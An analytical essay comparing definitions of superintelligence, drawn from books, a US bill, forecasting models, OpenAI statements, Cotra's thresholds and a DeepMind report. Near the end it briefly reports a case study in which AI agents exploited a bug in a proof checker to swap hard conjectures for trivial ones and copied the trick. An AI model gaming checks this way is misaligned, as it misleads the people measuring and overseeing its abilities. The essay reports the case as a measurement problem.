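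In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", which is choosing actions that lead to a desired outcome. They exclude problems that leave little room to improve on human performance, such as noughts and crosses. Their institute's draft treaty uses a different kind of definition, which covers AI with superhuman abilities great enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, regardless of how it compares with people at other tasks, such as writing novels.

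In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill that combines the two approaches. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity".

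The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a higher threshold. It describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Neither version requires a large margin or mentions the best humans.

The table applies each wording to three imaginary systems.

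| Text | Matches the median person at most tasks | Slightly better than the best people at nearly everything | Far better than the best people at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | No | No | Yes |
| Draft treaty | Only if it could destroy humanity | Only if it could destroy humanity | Yes, if its lead is enough to destroy humanity |
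| Bill, official summary | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Bill, press release | Only if it could destroy or disempower humanity | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the bill's two descriptions matters because the bill would ban superintelligence permanently but only pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Under the official summary, the permanent ban would begin at roughly the level that Google DeepMind's researchers call AGI. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that chatbots had already reached general intelligence in 2023, a prosecutor might argue that the ban covers products already on sale. Violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, so courts would need a more precise definition than either description provides. Courts may not have to settle this soon, because the bill seemed unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors introduced it, according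 to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that President Donald Trump had told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. He said that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Used this way, the term has no threshold and covers any AI system, including a spam filter.

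### Putting a number on the margin

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has tried to replace words such as "greatly" with a number. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires a superintelligence to outperform the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work, by a margin "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". This is the highest of the five main milestones that the group forecasts.

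| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Fully automate AI research and development, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Perform at least as well as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
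| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Under the more practical description in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Some of these terms have been redefined. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an earlier publication by members of the group, required a Superhuman AI Researcher to work 30 times as fast as the best human and in 30 times as many copies. By December 2025, the AI only had to match the productivity of the company's best researchers. Anyone who compares the group's old and new dates for this milestone is therefore partly comparing two definitions. The definition of superintelligence also became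 slightly easier to meet, since the earlier version required the lead at "every" cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also measured the gap differently, in doublings of skill. If the best architect is four times as good as the median one, the gap between them is two doublings. A superintelligence would then have to be four doublings above the best architect, or 16 times as good as the best and 64 times as good as the median.

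That calculation assumes that somebody can say what "four times as good" means. The December version uses rank instead and converts it to standard deviations, which measure distance from the middle of a bell curve. If *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median, then

*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × (*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional))

The median professional is at zero, so the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. Suppose the best translator is one in a thousand, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI would then have to be about 9.3 standard deviations above it. On a bell curve, only about one translator in a hundred billion billion would be that good, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

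The result also depends on the size of the profession. If the best translator were one in a million, the AI would need to be more than 14 standard deviations above the median. The AI Futures Project therefore imagines that everyone who took the SATs, the American university entrance tests, had professional training in the task. This gives every profession the same size, but nobody can observe the people in the comparison. The project suggests picturing repeated samples from parallel Earths.

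The number therefore makes the definition more exact but not much easier to test. It is still useful in a forecasting model, because readers can see which threshold the forecaster chose and try another. The project is also more specific than Bostrom about tasks and resources. Its superintelligence must be able to achieve the required lead in 95% of American remote-work jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

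### Does the threshold have to be exact?

People who define superintelligence this way usually care about its consequences, and the ones they fear or hope for follow most clearly from a large, general lead. People can often make up for a small disadvantage with extra staff, more time or luck. They can also get round a machine that is superhuman in only one field, for example by switching off a chess program they can't beat. They would have much more trouble finding a contest they could win against a machine that was far better than everyone at science, persuasion and planning. Such a machine could also solve scientific problems that no one has been able to solve.

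But a lead that large may not be necessary. Good's explosion needs a machine that is skilled at designing machines. Yudkowsky expects many problems in controlling AI to appear before full superintelligence, and says that assuming superintelligence is usually sufficient for an argument but rarely necessary. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets a lower threshold for the AI that worries him. It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", but doesn't have to be far smarter. The consequences would be hard to avoid at the level set by the traditional definition, but they may begin well below it.

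Critics can also object that nobody knows how to measure "greatly" or "domains of interest". Chess ratings predict how often one player will beat another, so a margin in chess has a clear meaning. General wisdom, one of Bostrom's examples, has no such rating system, and judges less wise than the machine might mistake its best advice for a blunder. The list of domains is just as uncertain. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, asked whether human-level AI has to match people only at work they can be paid for or at every mental task, even daydreaming. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of the same book, adds that we don't understand what we mean by "intelligence".

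The usual reply is that people would recognise a very large lead without an exact threshold. A lorryload of sand is clearly a heap, even though nobody can say how many grains a heap needs. If a machine cured several cancers, solved famous problems in a dozen sciences and negotiated an end to a long war in one month, most people would call it a superintelligence even though nobody had defined "greatly". This is a good answer to the claim that vagueness makes the definition meaningless.

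The vagueness is less helpful to forecasters, who have to date the change. How much it matters to them depends on how quickly AI moves from a slight lead to an enormous one. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes months in some runs and much longer in others, where progress stalls until more computing power is available. If the lead takes six months to go from slight to enormous, a disagreement over "greatly" can move a forecast by six months at most, but if it takes twenty years, two people watching the same machines could announce superintelligence up to twenty years apart.

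The reply doesn't help legislators much either. A ban on development has to take effect before there is a superintelligence to recognise, so they need a test they can apply to weaker systems. The official summary of Sanders and Casar's bill has one, because it sets the threshold at AI that matches people, but a ban at that threshold would also permanently cover much of what other people call AGI.

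## Better than the best humans even when they use AI

OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 defines superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". The first half resembles Bostrom's definitions, although it doesn't require a large margin. The second half requires the AI to beat people who are using AI themselves, and a physicist who loses to an AI when she works alone may still beat it when she has AI help.

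OpenAI called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the definition takes up only part of a sentence. It doesn't specify which AI the people may use. Depending on which AI is allowed, the threshold could be slightly higher than for beating unaided people, or so high that no machine could strictly meet it.

### How OpenAI arrived at the wording

Sam Altman had made almost the same comparison four months earlier on the Big Technology podcast, in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, published on 18 December. Altman complained that nobody had defined AGI properly and suggested agreeing that it had gone "whooshing by". He then offered a "candidate definition" of superintelligence, a system that can do "a better job being President of the United States", chief executive of a major company or head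 of a very large scientific laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the definition in full. The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* shortens the list of jobs but has the same words about AI assistance.

Altman has not always compared superintelligence with people who use AI. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it made scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). In New Delhi in February 2026 he said that superintelligence would at some point do a better job as head of a major company "than any executive, certainly me" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). In that remark he doesn't say whether the executive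 has AI.

| Occasion | What the AI has to do | May the people use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Die Welt, September 2025 | Make discoveries that people can't make on their own | No |
| Big Technology podcast, December 2025 | Do a better job than anyone as president, chief executive or head of a laboratory | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Do a better job than any executive as head of a major company | Not mentioned |
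| OpenAI's policy paper, April 2026 | Outperform the smartest humans | Yes |

Sam Altman has also used a standard based on scientific progress instead of a comparison between AI and individual people. Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in technological breakthroughs* quotes him as saying that superintelligence would seem to have arrived if the world's rate of scientific progress tripled, or perhaps rose tenfold. People and AI working together could achieve that even if neither could alone.

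These differences affect how to read his forecasts. In September 2025 he thought it "very plausible" that in "another couple of years" AI would make discoveries that people couldn't make unaided. In New Delhi he said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be "a couple of years away". He didn't say that this forecast was about beating people who use AI, though someone who had heard only the podcast in between would probably assume it was.

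According to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*, Altman told journalists in New Delhi that an OpenAI model had solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems with no previously published proofs. This is evidence of what the model can do, but to compare it with AI-assisted people, we would also need to know how many of the ten a leading mathematician could solve with the same model, or with an older one.

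The policy paper has a similar gap. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that OpenAI considers the transition to superintelligence already under way, because its best systems have gone from doing tasks that take people minutes to doing tasks that take hours, and may soon manage projects that take months. The paper's opening, which Patheos reproduces, describes the hours-long tasks as ones "people used to need hours to do". "Used to" suggests a comparison with people before they had AI. That comparison can show that machines are overtaking unaided people, but the people in OpenAI's definition have AI and may be getting faster too.

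### The case for letting people use AI

An employer who is thinking of replacing an expert with an AI can usually keep the expert and have her use the AI instead. Suppose an accountant working alone finds 85 of the 100 mistakes in a company's tax records. An AI finds 90, and the two together find 96. If the company replaces her with the AI, it will miss six more mistakes than if she stayed and used it. A definition that compares the AI with the accountant working alone would rank the AI above her, even though the company still has a good reason to employ her.

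Experts who work without AI may also become hard to find. Genewein and colleagues begin their report by encouraging human readers to have an AI assistant summarise it, and they offer a summary written by people to anyone who has no assistant. In New Delhi, Altman described AI tools as part of a "collective external lattice" around human thinking. If researchers use AI every day to plan experiments, write programs and check proofs, a test that compares a new AI system with researchers who can't use AI measures how well those researchers cope without their usual tools.

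The comparison with AI-assisted people is also useful for thinking about control, because people who supervise a powerful AI will probably use other AI systems to check its work. If even the best of them, with the best available help, make its work worse whenever they intervene, they can no longer supervise it by correcting its mistakes, which is one of the main practical ways to do so. A comparison with unaided people wouldn't show when that happens, because unaided people could fall behind much earlier.

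These are good reasons to include AI-assisted people in a definition, but weaker reasons to drop unaided people, who provide a fixed reference because their performance doesn't improve with each better model.

### Which AI may the people use?

"Assisted by AI" could mean at least three things. People might be allowed to use the system being judged, or only earlier or weaker systems, such as those already on sale when a company finishes a new model. Or the definition might set a permanent list of allowed tools.

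Suppose an engineer attempts 100 difficult design problems. She solves 60 without AI and 75 with the best AI sold last year. A new AI solves 85 by itself, and the engineer solves 90 with it.

| What the engineer may use | Her score | New AI alone | Does the AI win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 85 | Yes |
| Last year's AI | 75 | 85 | Yes |
| The new AI | 90 | 85 | No |

The new AI is equally capable in every row. It would count as superhuman at these problems if people could use only last year's AI, but not if they could use the new one.

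Allowing people an earlier AI fits the situation where a company has built a model but not yet released it, and everyone outside has only older ones. But whether the new model beats those people then depends partly on how long the company waits. If it keeps a model to itself for two years while it trains a better one, the better model only has to beat people with two-year-old tools. An equally good model from a rival that sells every model as soon as it is ready has to beat people with much newer tools, and may fail.

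The result can also change after the release. Suppose the company sells the new AI, and a year later finishes a successor that solves 88 of the problems by itself. The engineer, who can now use the previous model, solves 90. The successor fails the test, although its predecessor passed with 85, because the engineer's score rose by more than the AI's did.

A fixed list of tools avoids this. If the list includes only AI systems that were on sale on 1 January 2026, the engineer's score stays at 75 and both new machines beat it. Researchers could repeat the test years later and get comparable results if somebody kept the old systems running. The list would also have to limit how much each system can be used, because a person who can run an old model ten thousand times and keep the best answer is much harder to beat than one who can run it once. But a fixed list gradually becomes unrealistic.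 By 2036, experts who use only the tools of January 2026 might be as hard to find as experts who work without AI.

OpenAI's wording is compatible with all three, but its reference to the smartest people with AI most naturally suggests people using the best AI they can get. On that reading, a new system would be compared with people using an older one until its release, and usually with people using the new system itself after that. It could therefore qualify as a superintelligence before its release and stop qualifying afterwards.

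### The moving baseline

Any definition based on human performance has a version of this problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their technology, education and textbooks improve, which makes human performance "a moving target". An engineering student today can solve problems that a brilliant engineer in 1800 could not have solved, largely because she has learned methods invented since then. AI could raise the baseline much faster, since a new model can improve the work of millions of people within weeks.

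Genewein and colleagues keep the baseline still by allowing people only the technology of 2010.

The problem now also affects policy. Under OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, the limits on superintelligence "relative to people" could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and "as human capabilities grow". The company didn't specify whether human capabilities include what people can do with AI. Altman also left this open in a post on the same day, reprinted by NDTV Profit, in which he called the idea "high-level" and said "the details will matter a lot".

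Suppose regulators allowed AI to be at most 20% more capable than the best people, who score 100 with the AI they have now. Developers could build a system that scored 120. Once it was on sale, people could score at least 120 by accepting its answers, so the limit would rise to 144, and after the next release to about 173. This kind of limit would slow developers down, because they would have to release each system before building the next, but it would never stop them at any particular level. If "human capabilities" meant what people can do without AI, the limit would stay close to 120 unless people themselves improved.

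Besides that limit, OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before they passed each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds could be fixed in advance. But anyone writing a rule "relative to people" has to decide which tools those people can use, as with a definition of superintelligence, and a wrong decision in the rule would have legal consequences.

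### Why a person who always defers gets a draw

If people may use the AI being judged, they can avoid losing to it by copying all its answers. They would then get the same score as the AI, even though they contributed nothing.

The AI alone can therefore outperform a person using it only if the person makes things worse, either by taking up time or money or by overruling the AI when it is right.

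Suppose a hospital has an AI that reads 100 X-rays and gets 95 right. A radiologist checks its conclusions and overrules eight of them. In six of those cases the AI was right, so she replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In the other two it was wrong and she corrects it. Their joint score is

95 − 6 + 2 = 91

The human contribution is the joint score minus the AI's score. Here it is minus four, so the hospital would get more correct readings from the AI alone.

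In general, the joint score is the AI's score, minus the correct answers the person overrides, plus the errors she corrects. The table compares her with two colleagues who use the same AI on the same X-rays.

| Radiologist | Correct answers spoiled | Errors corrected | Joint score | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Overrules too often | 6 | 2 | 91 | −4 |
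| Overrules only when she is right | 0 | 2 | 97 | +2 |

The last two radiologists may know the same amount about X-rays, since both spot the same two errors, but only one knows when to distrust her own judgement. The AI loses to her, outperforms the other, and matches the colleague who always defers to it.

Even where the result would otherwise be a draw, the AI can win on speed. If the AI needs a second for each X-ray and a radiologist spends a minute confirming its answer, the AI alone will read far more X-rays in a day, even if she never changes an answer. In a contest that depends on speed, such as responding to a cyberattack, the delay from checking could decide the outcome. But the radiologist could avoid nearly all of the delay by telling the AI to read the X-rays without her. It is then hard to say whether she is still a person assisted by AI or has left the AI to do the work.

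Read literally, OpenAI's definition requires that people using the system do worse than the system alone. That seems too strict, because even if nobody could improve on the system's work, people who simply deferred to it would tie with it. A more reasonable version would count a tie as enough. A system would then qualify if even the people most likely to improve on its work could not do so.

### Does this measure the AI or its users?

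The X-ray example also shows a weakness in the criterion. The AI's own score affects both sides of the comparison equally, so it cancels out. The result depends only on whether people change more of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

A poor AI could therefore outperform a human who uses it, while an excellent AI might not. Suppose an AI reads only 60 of the 100 X-rays correctly, and a careless radiologist corrects four of its errors but changes ten of its right answers to wrong ones. Their joint score is 54, so the AI does better alone. If an AI reads 99 correctly and a radiologist corrects its one error without changing any right answers, their joint score is 100, so the AI does worse alone.

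Changing the hospital's software could also change the result. If the software showed how confident the AI was in each answer, radiologists might stop overruling it when it was almost certainly right. The combined score of radiologists and AI would rise, and the AI might no longer qualify as superintelligent, even though it read X-rays exactly as well as before. A company that wanted to announce a superintelligence would therefore have an incentive to make its system difficult to work with.

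Defenders of the definition can reply that it refers to the smartest humans, which deals with the worst cases. Someone who scores lower with an AI than she would by copying it is not using it very intelligently. But a brilliant radiologist may not know when an unfamiliar machine is more reliable than she is, and nobody has much practice with a machine that has only just been built. In January, experts using a new system might do worse than it does alone, and by June they might do better, in which case it would have met the definition for only five months.

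A better repair is to require that the AI also beat the best people when they work without it. If a good radiologist working alone reads 85 X-rays correctly, the AI that reads only 60 correctly is excluded, however badly people use it. The AI that reads 95 correctly would meet this second condition, leaving only the question of whether anyone could improve on its answers. Together, the two conditions are close to a combination of Bostrom's comparison and OpenAI's, except that Bostrom requires a large lead over unaided people.

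Before anyone can say that people no longer add anything, they also have to agree on how much each kind of mistake counts. The radiologist who overruled the AI eight times lowered the joint score by four points. But suppose the two errors she corrected were missed cancers, while the six she introduced only led to unnecessary follow-up scans. Most hospitals would want to keep her. If each cancer she caught adds ten points and each unnecessary scan subtracts one, she contributes 20 − 6 = 14 points instead of minus four.

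The objection is therefore a good reason not to use this comparison by itself to measure an AI's ability. It has less force if the purpose is to predict what employers will do. A hospital can only use the radiologists it can hire and train. If they consistently make the AI's readings worse, the hospital has a reason to stop consulting them, whatever the explanation.

### "Human obsolescence"

Genewein and colleagues consider a related definition called "human obsolescence". A system would count as a superintelligence if it scored virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people. In the terms used above, the human contribution would be about zero. The score would measure general intelligence across a wide range of tasks, so a chess program couldn't qualify just because nobody can improve its chess.

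Under this definition, the AI only has to match a team of people who use it, so people can't disqualify it by deferring to it. The definition also removes the need to decide which tools people may use, since the team already includes the AI. If people get better tools that let them add something new, the AI no longer qualifies, as intended.

Genewein and colleagues think this definition would set a higher threshold than their main one, which compares AI with a large organisation of experts. The threshold would be much higher if people could keep using AI to extend their own abilities long after AI had become superintelligent by the main definition. Suppose a system did ten years of a whole research field's work in one year, but a team of physicists could help it get 5% more done. The system would comfortably outperform the field as it was in 2010 without making the physicists obsolete.

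Genewein and colleagues decided against the definition partly because it "invites a common oversight". People might no longer be able to improve on a powerful AI's thinking, but they would still be needed to apply it to things people find useful and worthwhile. An AI architect might design any house better than a human could, but a family would still have to decide whether they wanted a third bedroom or a larger garden. The researchers conclude that people in this position would be "far from" obsolete.

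That is a better argument against the name than against the threshold. One could keep the threshold and call it, say, "no human contribution". But a fair test would require giving the AI the same instructions whether it worked alone or with people. If it had to guess what the family wanted when it worked alone, the family would always add something by being there, and no system would ever qualify.

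The definition would also be hard to test. If one group of scientists fails to improve an AI's results, another group might succeed, or the same group might succeed by dividing the work differently. One success is enough to show that people still contribute, but many failures can't prove that they don't, only make it more likely.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The researcher Ajeya Cotra approaches the same question by imagining what would happen if everyone in a sector of the economy stopped working. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she describes three thresholds that machines could cross.

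Machines reach adequacy in a sector when they can produce at least a little without any people. Farming hasn't reached this threshold, because tractors and combine harvesters can't run farms by themselves. Cotra expects that harvests would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, but without people they would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farming needs both people and machines. Cotra also doubts that AI research has reached adequacy. She thinks that AI agents left to continue it alone would probably get stuck within weeks. This would be hard to test, since no company would hand its research over to machines that could barely keep it going.

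AI reaches parity in a sector when the sector would lose more by giving up its AI than its people. People may still be better at many important parts of the work at that point. AI reaches supremacy when the sector would produce more without people than with them.

Algebra shows how these relate to definitions of superintelligence. Let *T* be what people and AI produce together, *H* what people produce without AI, and *A* what AI produces without people. Removing the people reduces output by *T* − *A*, and removing the AI reduces it by *T* − *H*. At parity the second reduction is larger than the first, so *A* > *H*.

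| Threshold | Effect of removing everybody | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, but not to zero | *A* > 0 |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would without AI | *A* > *H* |
| Supremacy | Output rises | *A* > *T* |

Parity therefore resembles the traditional comparison with unaided people, applied to a whole sector, while supremacy resembles OpenAI's comparison with people who can use the same AI. A sector can reach parity and still be far from supremacy. Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units, people alone would produce 30, and AI alone would produce 31. The sector has reached parity, but it would still lose 69% of its output if all the people left.

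Cotra's own definition of the "full automation" of AI research falls between them. It is met if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. The AI alone must then manage more than 75 of the 100 units. She calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary", and anyone can choose a stricter or looser one, so her definition is easier to adapt than OpenAI's wording, in which the AI either outperforms people or doesn't.

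Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. A person with a chess program can draw against another program by playing every move their own program recommends, just as the radiologist always defers. She calls the person "pure deadweight", because the person has to be paid and fed but doesn't improve any of the moves. Anyone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would use the program alone.

Supremacy differs from OpenAI's definition because it is about productivity, which includes the cost of employing people. A person who always defers to the AI costs money and adds nothing, so they lower productivity. OpenAI's wording doesn't mention cost. If only the quality of the work counts, the same person ties with the AI, so the AI has not outperformed them.

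The two tests also differ in whose contribution matters. Cotra's involves removing everybody, while OpenAI's refers to the smartest humans. Suppose a laboratory employs a thousand researchers, of whom 990 slow its AI down and ten make it noticeably better. Dismissing all of them might increase the laboratory's output. If it did, the laboratory would have reached supremacy by Cotra's test. But the AI would still fail OpenAI's test on the same-AI reading, because the ten best researchers would do better with the AI than it did by itself.

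Supremacy in one sector is also much narrower than superintelligence. But Cotra argues that producing AI, from mining and power plants to chip factories, takes such varied skills that machines supreme at it would also be supreme at practically any physical task with a measurable result. She means goals that one could explain to an alien, who could then judge whether somebody had achieved them, such as launching a rocket or mining a quantity of ore. She writes that people would be "worse than useless" for such goals.

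Altman's three jobs are harder to judge in this way. An alien could probably recognise a laboratory's discovery and could learn to read a company's accounts. But it could not tell which of two presidents had done the better job without knowing what Americans wanted from a president, and Americans disagree about that. A president also has to persuade people to go along with decisions they dislike. Hindustan Times reported that Altman said in New Delhi that people seem "hard-wired to care about other people much more than we care about machines". A machine with better judgement than any president with an AI adviser could still do the job worse if citizens rejected its decisions because a machine had made them.

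## Better than large organisations, and measures without a human yardstick

Designing and building an airliner takes thousands of engineers, and a machine might outperform each of them individually and still be unable to do what their company does. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) therefore compares superintelligence with large organisations. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

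The report illustrates this with groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them and do the same work at least ten times faster. This definition resembles the top DeepMind level, but the comparison is with groups of experts instead of individuals.

### What each part of the definition is for

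| Part of the definition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Virtually all tasks | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could qualify with one superhuman skill |
| Large groups of experts | Judges would have to decide whether a million copies of an AI are one competitor or a million |
| Good coordination | An AI could win because the people wasted years on office politics |
| Ten years on one problem | An AI could win because the people had no time for serious research |
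| Technology of 2010 | The people could build a superintelligence and let it do the work |
| Ten times the speed | An AI could qualify by doing slightly better work in the same ten years |

Genewein and colleagues set the human benchmark at the best result that people could achieve, whether from one brilliant individual or from a group of the ideal size drawn from everyone on Earth. That could mean one poet for a sonnet and 20,000 physicists and engineers for a particle accelerator. A system that meets this definition therefore also beats the best individual at virtually everything, though not necessarily by the wide margin that Bostrom requires.

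The speed requirement makes the threshold much higher. A team of 20,000 experts does 200,000 person-years of work in a decade, and the AI has to do better within a year. For some tasks, no AI could do this. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years can't be finished in one. The DeepMind report lists such delays among the limits on any superintelligence. Since it states the factor of ten loosely ("say, by a factor of 10 or more"), it seems fair to apply it only to the time spent thinking.

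### The 2010 rule

Limiting people to the technology of 2010 as a starting point doesn't stop them from building a superintelligence and giving it the task, because they can still invent things, and given a century they might invent one. The definition therefore needs the ten-year limit as well. Genewein and colleagues say that ten years would not be enough to build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. The history of the field supports this, since the world's real AI researchers started with that technology in 2010, had an entire chip industry behind them, and hadn't built a superintelligence by 2020. The imagined experts would be better coordinated, but they would also have to leave time for the original task.

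Fixing the year keeps the human baseline constant, but it does not restrict what the AI knows. If the task is to develop a wheat that resists a new fungus, the experts begin without CRISPR gene editing, which researchers introduced in 2012, while the AI has read thousands of papers about it. The AI might win partly because it knows about human discoveries that the experts have never heard of. That advantage grows every year, so the threshold gradually becomes easier to reach. A system built in 2040 would have thirty more years of science to draw on than the experts.

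One remedy would be to train the AI only on text from before 2010. To explore whether AI can form new concepts, the DeepMind report imagines a more extreme version of this experiment, in which a modern model is trained on the usual quantity of text but only pre-Newtonian science. It considers it highly unlikely that the model could arrive at general relativity. If that is right, some of an AI's apparent advantage in intelligence over the experts of 2010 could come from knowledge gained since then. The problem is smaller for tasks such as running a company or negotiating a treaty, which depend less on recent discoveries.

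### Why compare AI with organisations at all?

A company that had an AI as good as its best engineer wouldn't run just one copy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, that spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these make

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

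which they round down to ten, with a warning that each number is uncertain. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply the computing available, in effect, by ten billion. For every copy of an AI that somebody can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. The human equivalent of such a system is a workforce, and comparing it with one person would say little about what it could do.

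A workforce of copies would also give an employer advantages that none has today. Copying an AI copies its memory too, so a laboratory could train one specialist and have ten thousand copies of it the same afternoon. An AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management.

The other reason is that people achieve most things together. The DeepMind report points out that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he'd had to grow or hunt his own food. It also cites an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. An AI could therefore be better than the best chip designer and still be a poor replacement for the chip industry.

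Under this definition, many copies of an AI system can together be a superintelligence even if no single copy is a genius. If individual systems stopped improving at about human level, developers could still run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence.

Human organisations benefit from dividing up work and from having different kinds of specialist. Copies of one model can divide up work, but it is less clear that they can specialise. If a doctor misunderstands a symptom, a thousand copies of that doctor will misunderstand it too. Developers can give copies different instructions or training, but Genewein and colleagues call it an open research question how much a group of similar models gains from working together. This uncertainty is a good reason to judge the group's results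 directly instead of multiplying one copy's ability by the number of copies.

### A country of geniuses, and humanity combined

Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a system on a similar scale. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines the geniuses as millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The copies work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together.

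A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year, which is 50 times the work of 20,000 experts over a decade. By that count, Amodei's country easily passes DeepMind's threshold, but in practice it might not, because the copies could duplicate one another's work or spend most of the year waiting for experiments. Amodei's "most relevant fields" is also less demanding than DeepMind's "virtually all tasks". Amodei specifies how many workers there are, how fast they are and how good each one is, while DeepMind specifies what they have to accomplish. It is easier to tell when Amodei's definition has been met, since one can count copies and measure their speed without staging a contest against human experts.

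Other people compare superintelligence with the whole of humanity, as in the news article that described OpenAI's version as exceeding "the collective brilliance of humanity". This could mean that AI does more total thinking than eight billion people, which enough copies of a mediocre system could achieve. Or it could mean that AI gets better results than humanity could if everyone cooperated. That threshold is at least as high as DeepMind's, because everyone on Earth includes every possible team of experts. For many problems it may not be much higher, since the ten-millionth mathematician probably adds little to a proof. A forecast that AI will be "smarter than all humans combined" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which meaning they intend.

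### Could anyone run the comparison?

The obvious objection to DeepMind's definition is that nobody could carry out the test. At $100,000 per expert per year, the 200,000 person-years for a single problem would cost $20 billion, and the definition covers virtually all problems. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010.

History can replace some of the missing experiments. Researchers could list problems that were open in 2010 and that large fields have since failed to solve, then check whether an AI solves them within a year. The revised DeepMind report mentions several recent AI results roughly like this, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and faster ways to multiply matrices. But few such problems have had tens of thousands of people working on them full time. The list would also favour the AI, because it would include only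 problems that people had failed to solve. A fair comparison would also include tasks that people have completed since 2010, such as developing new vaccines, and the AI would have to complete them faster without having read the answers.

Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how to design a practical benchmark for general superhuman ability, because people can't check enough of the answers and automatic checkers can be fooled. They describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Counting the accepted proofs would have overestimated the group's ability.

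The objection is therefore correct if the definition is meant to certify that a particular system is a superintelligence. It matters less for the researchers' own purpose, which is to discuss how AI might develop beyond human level. They offer the 10-year contest to give their definition "a bit more flavor", and say they don't need a precise threshold as long as the gap between AGI and superintelligence is large. A forecaster does need one, because two people who accept the definition and agree on what a system can do could still disagree for years about whether it would win a contest that nobody can hold.

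### The Legg–Hutter score

Another approach is to leave people out of the measurement. Ordinary intelligence tests work well for humans, but in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter argue that they are clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a learning algorithm, and that some of the tests' tasks are trivial for a machine. They describe their alternative at greater length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both also helped write the DeepMind report, which uses their score as the theoretical basis for treating intelligence as a continuous scale.

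The idea is that a more intelligent agent achieves its goals in a wider range of situations. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen so far |
| μ | A task: a rule for how the world responds to each action and how much reward it gives |
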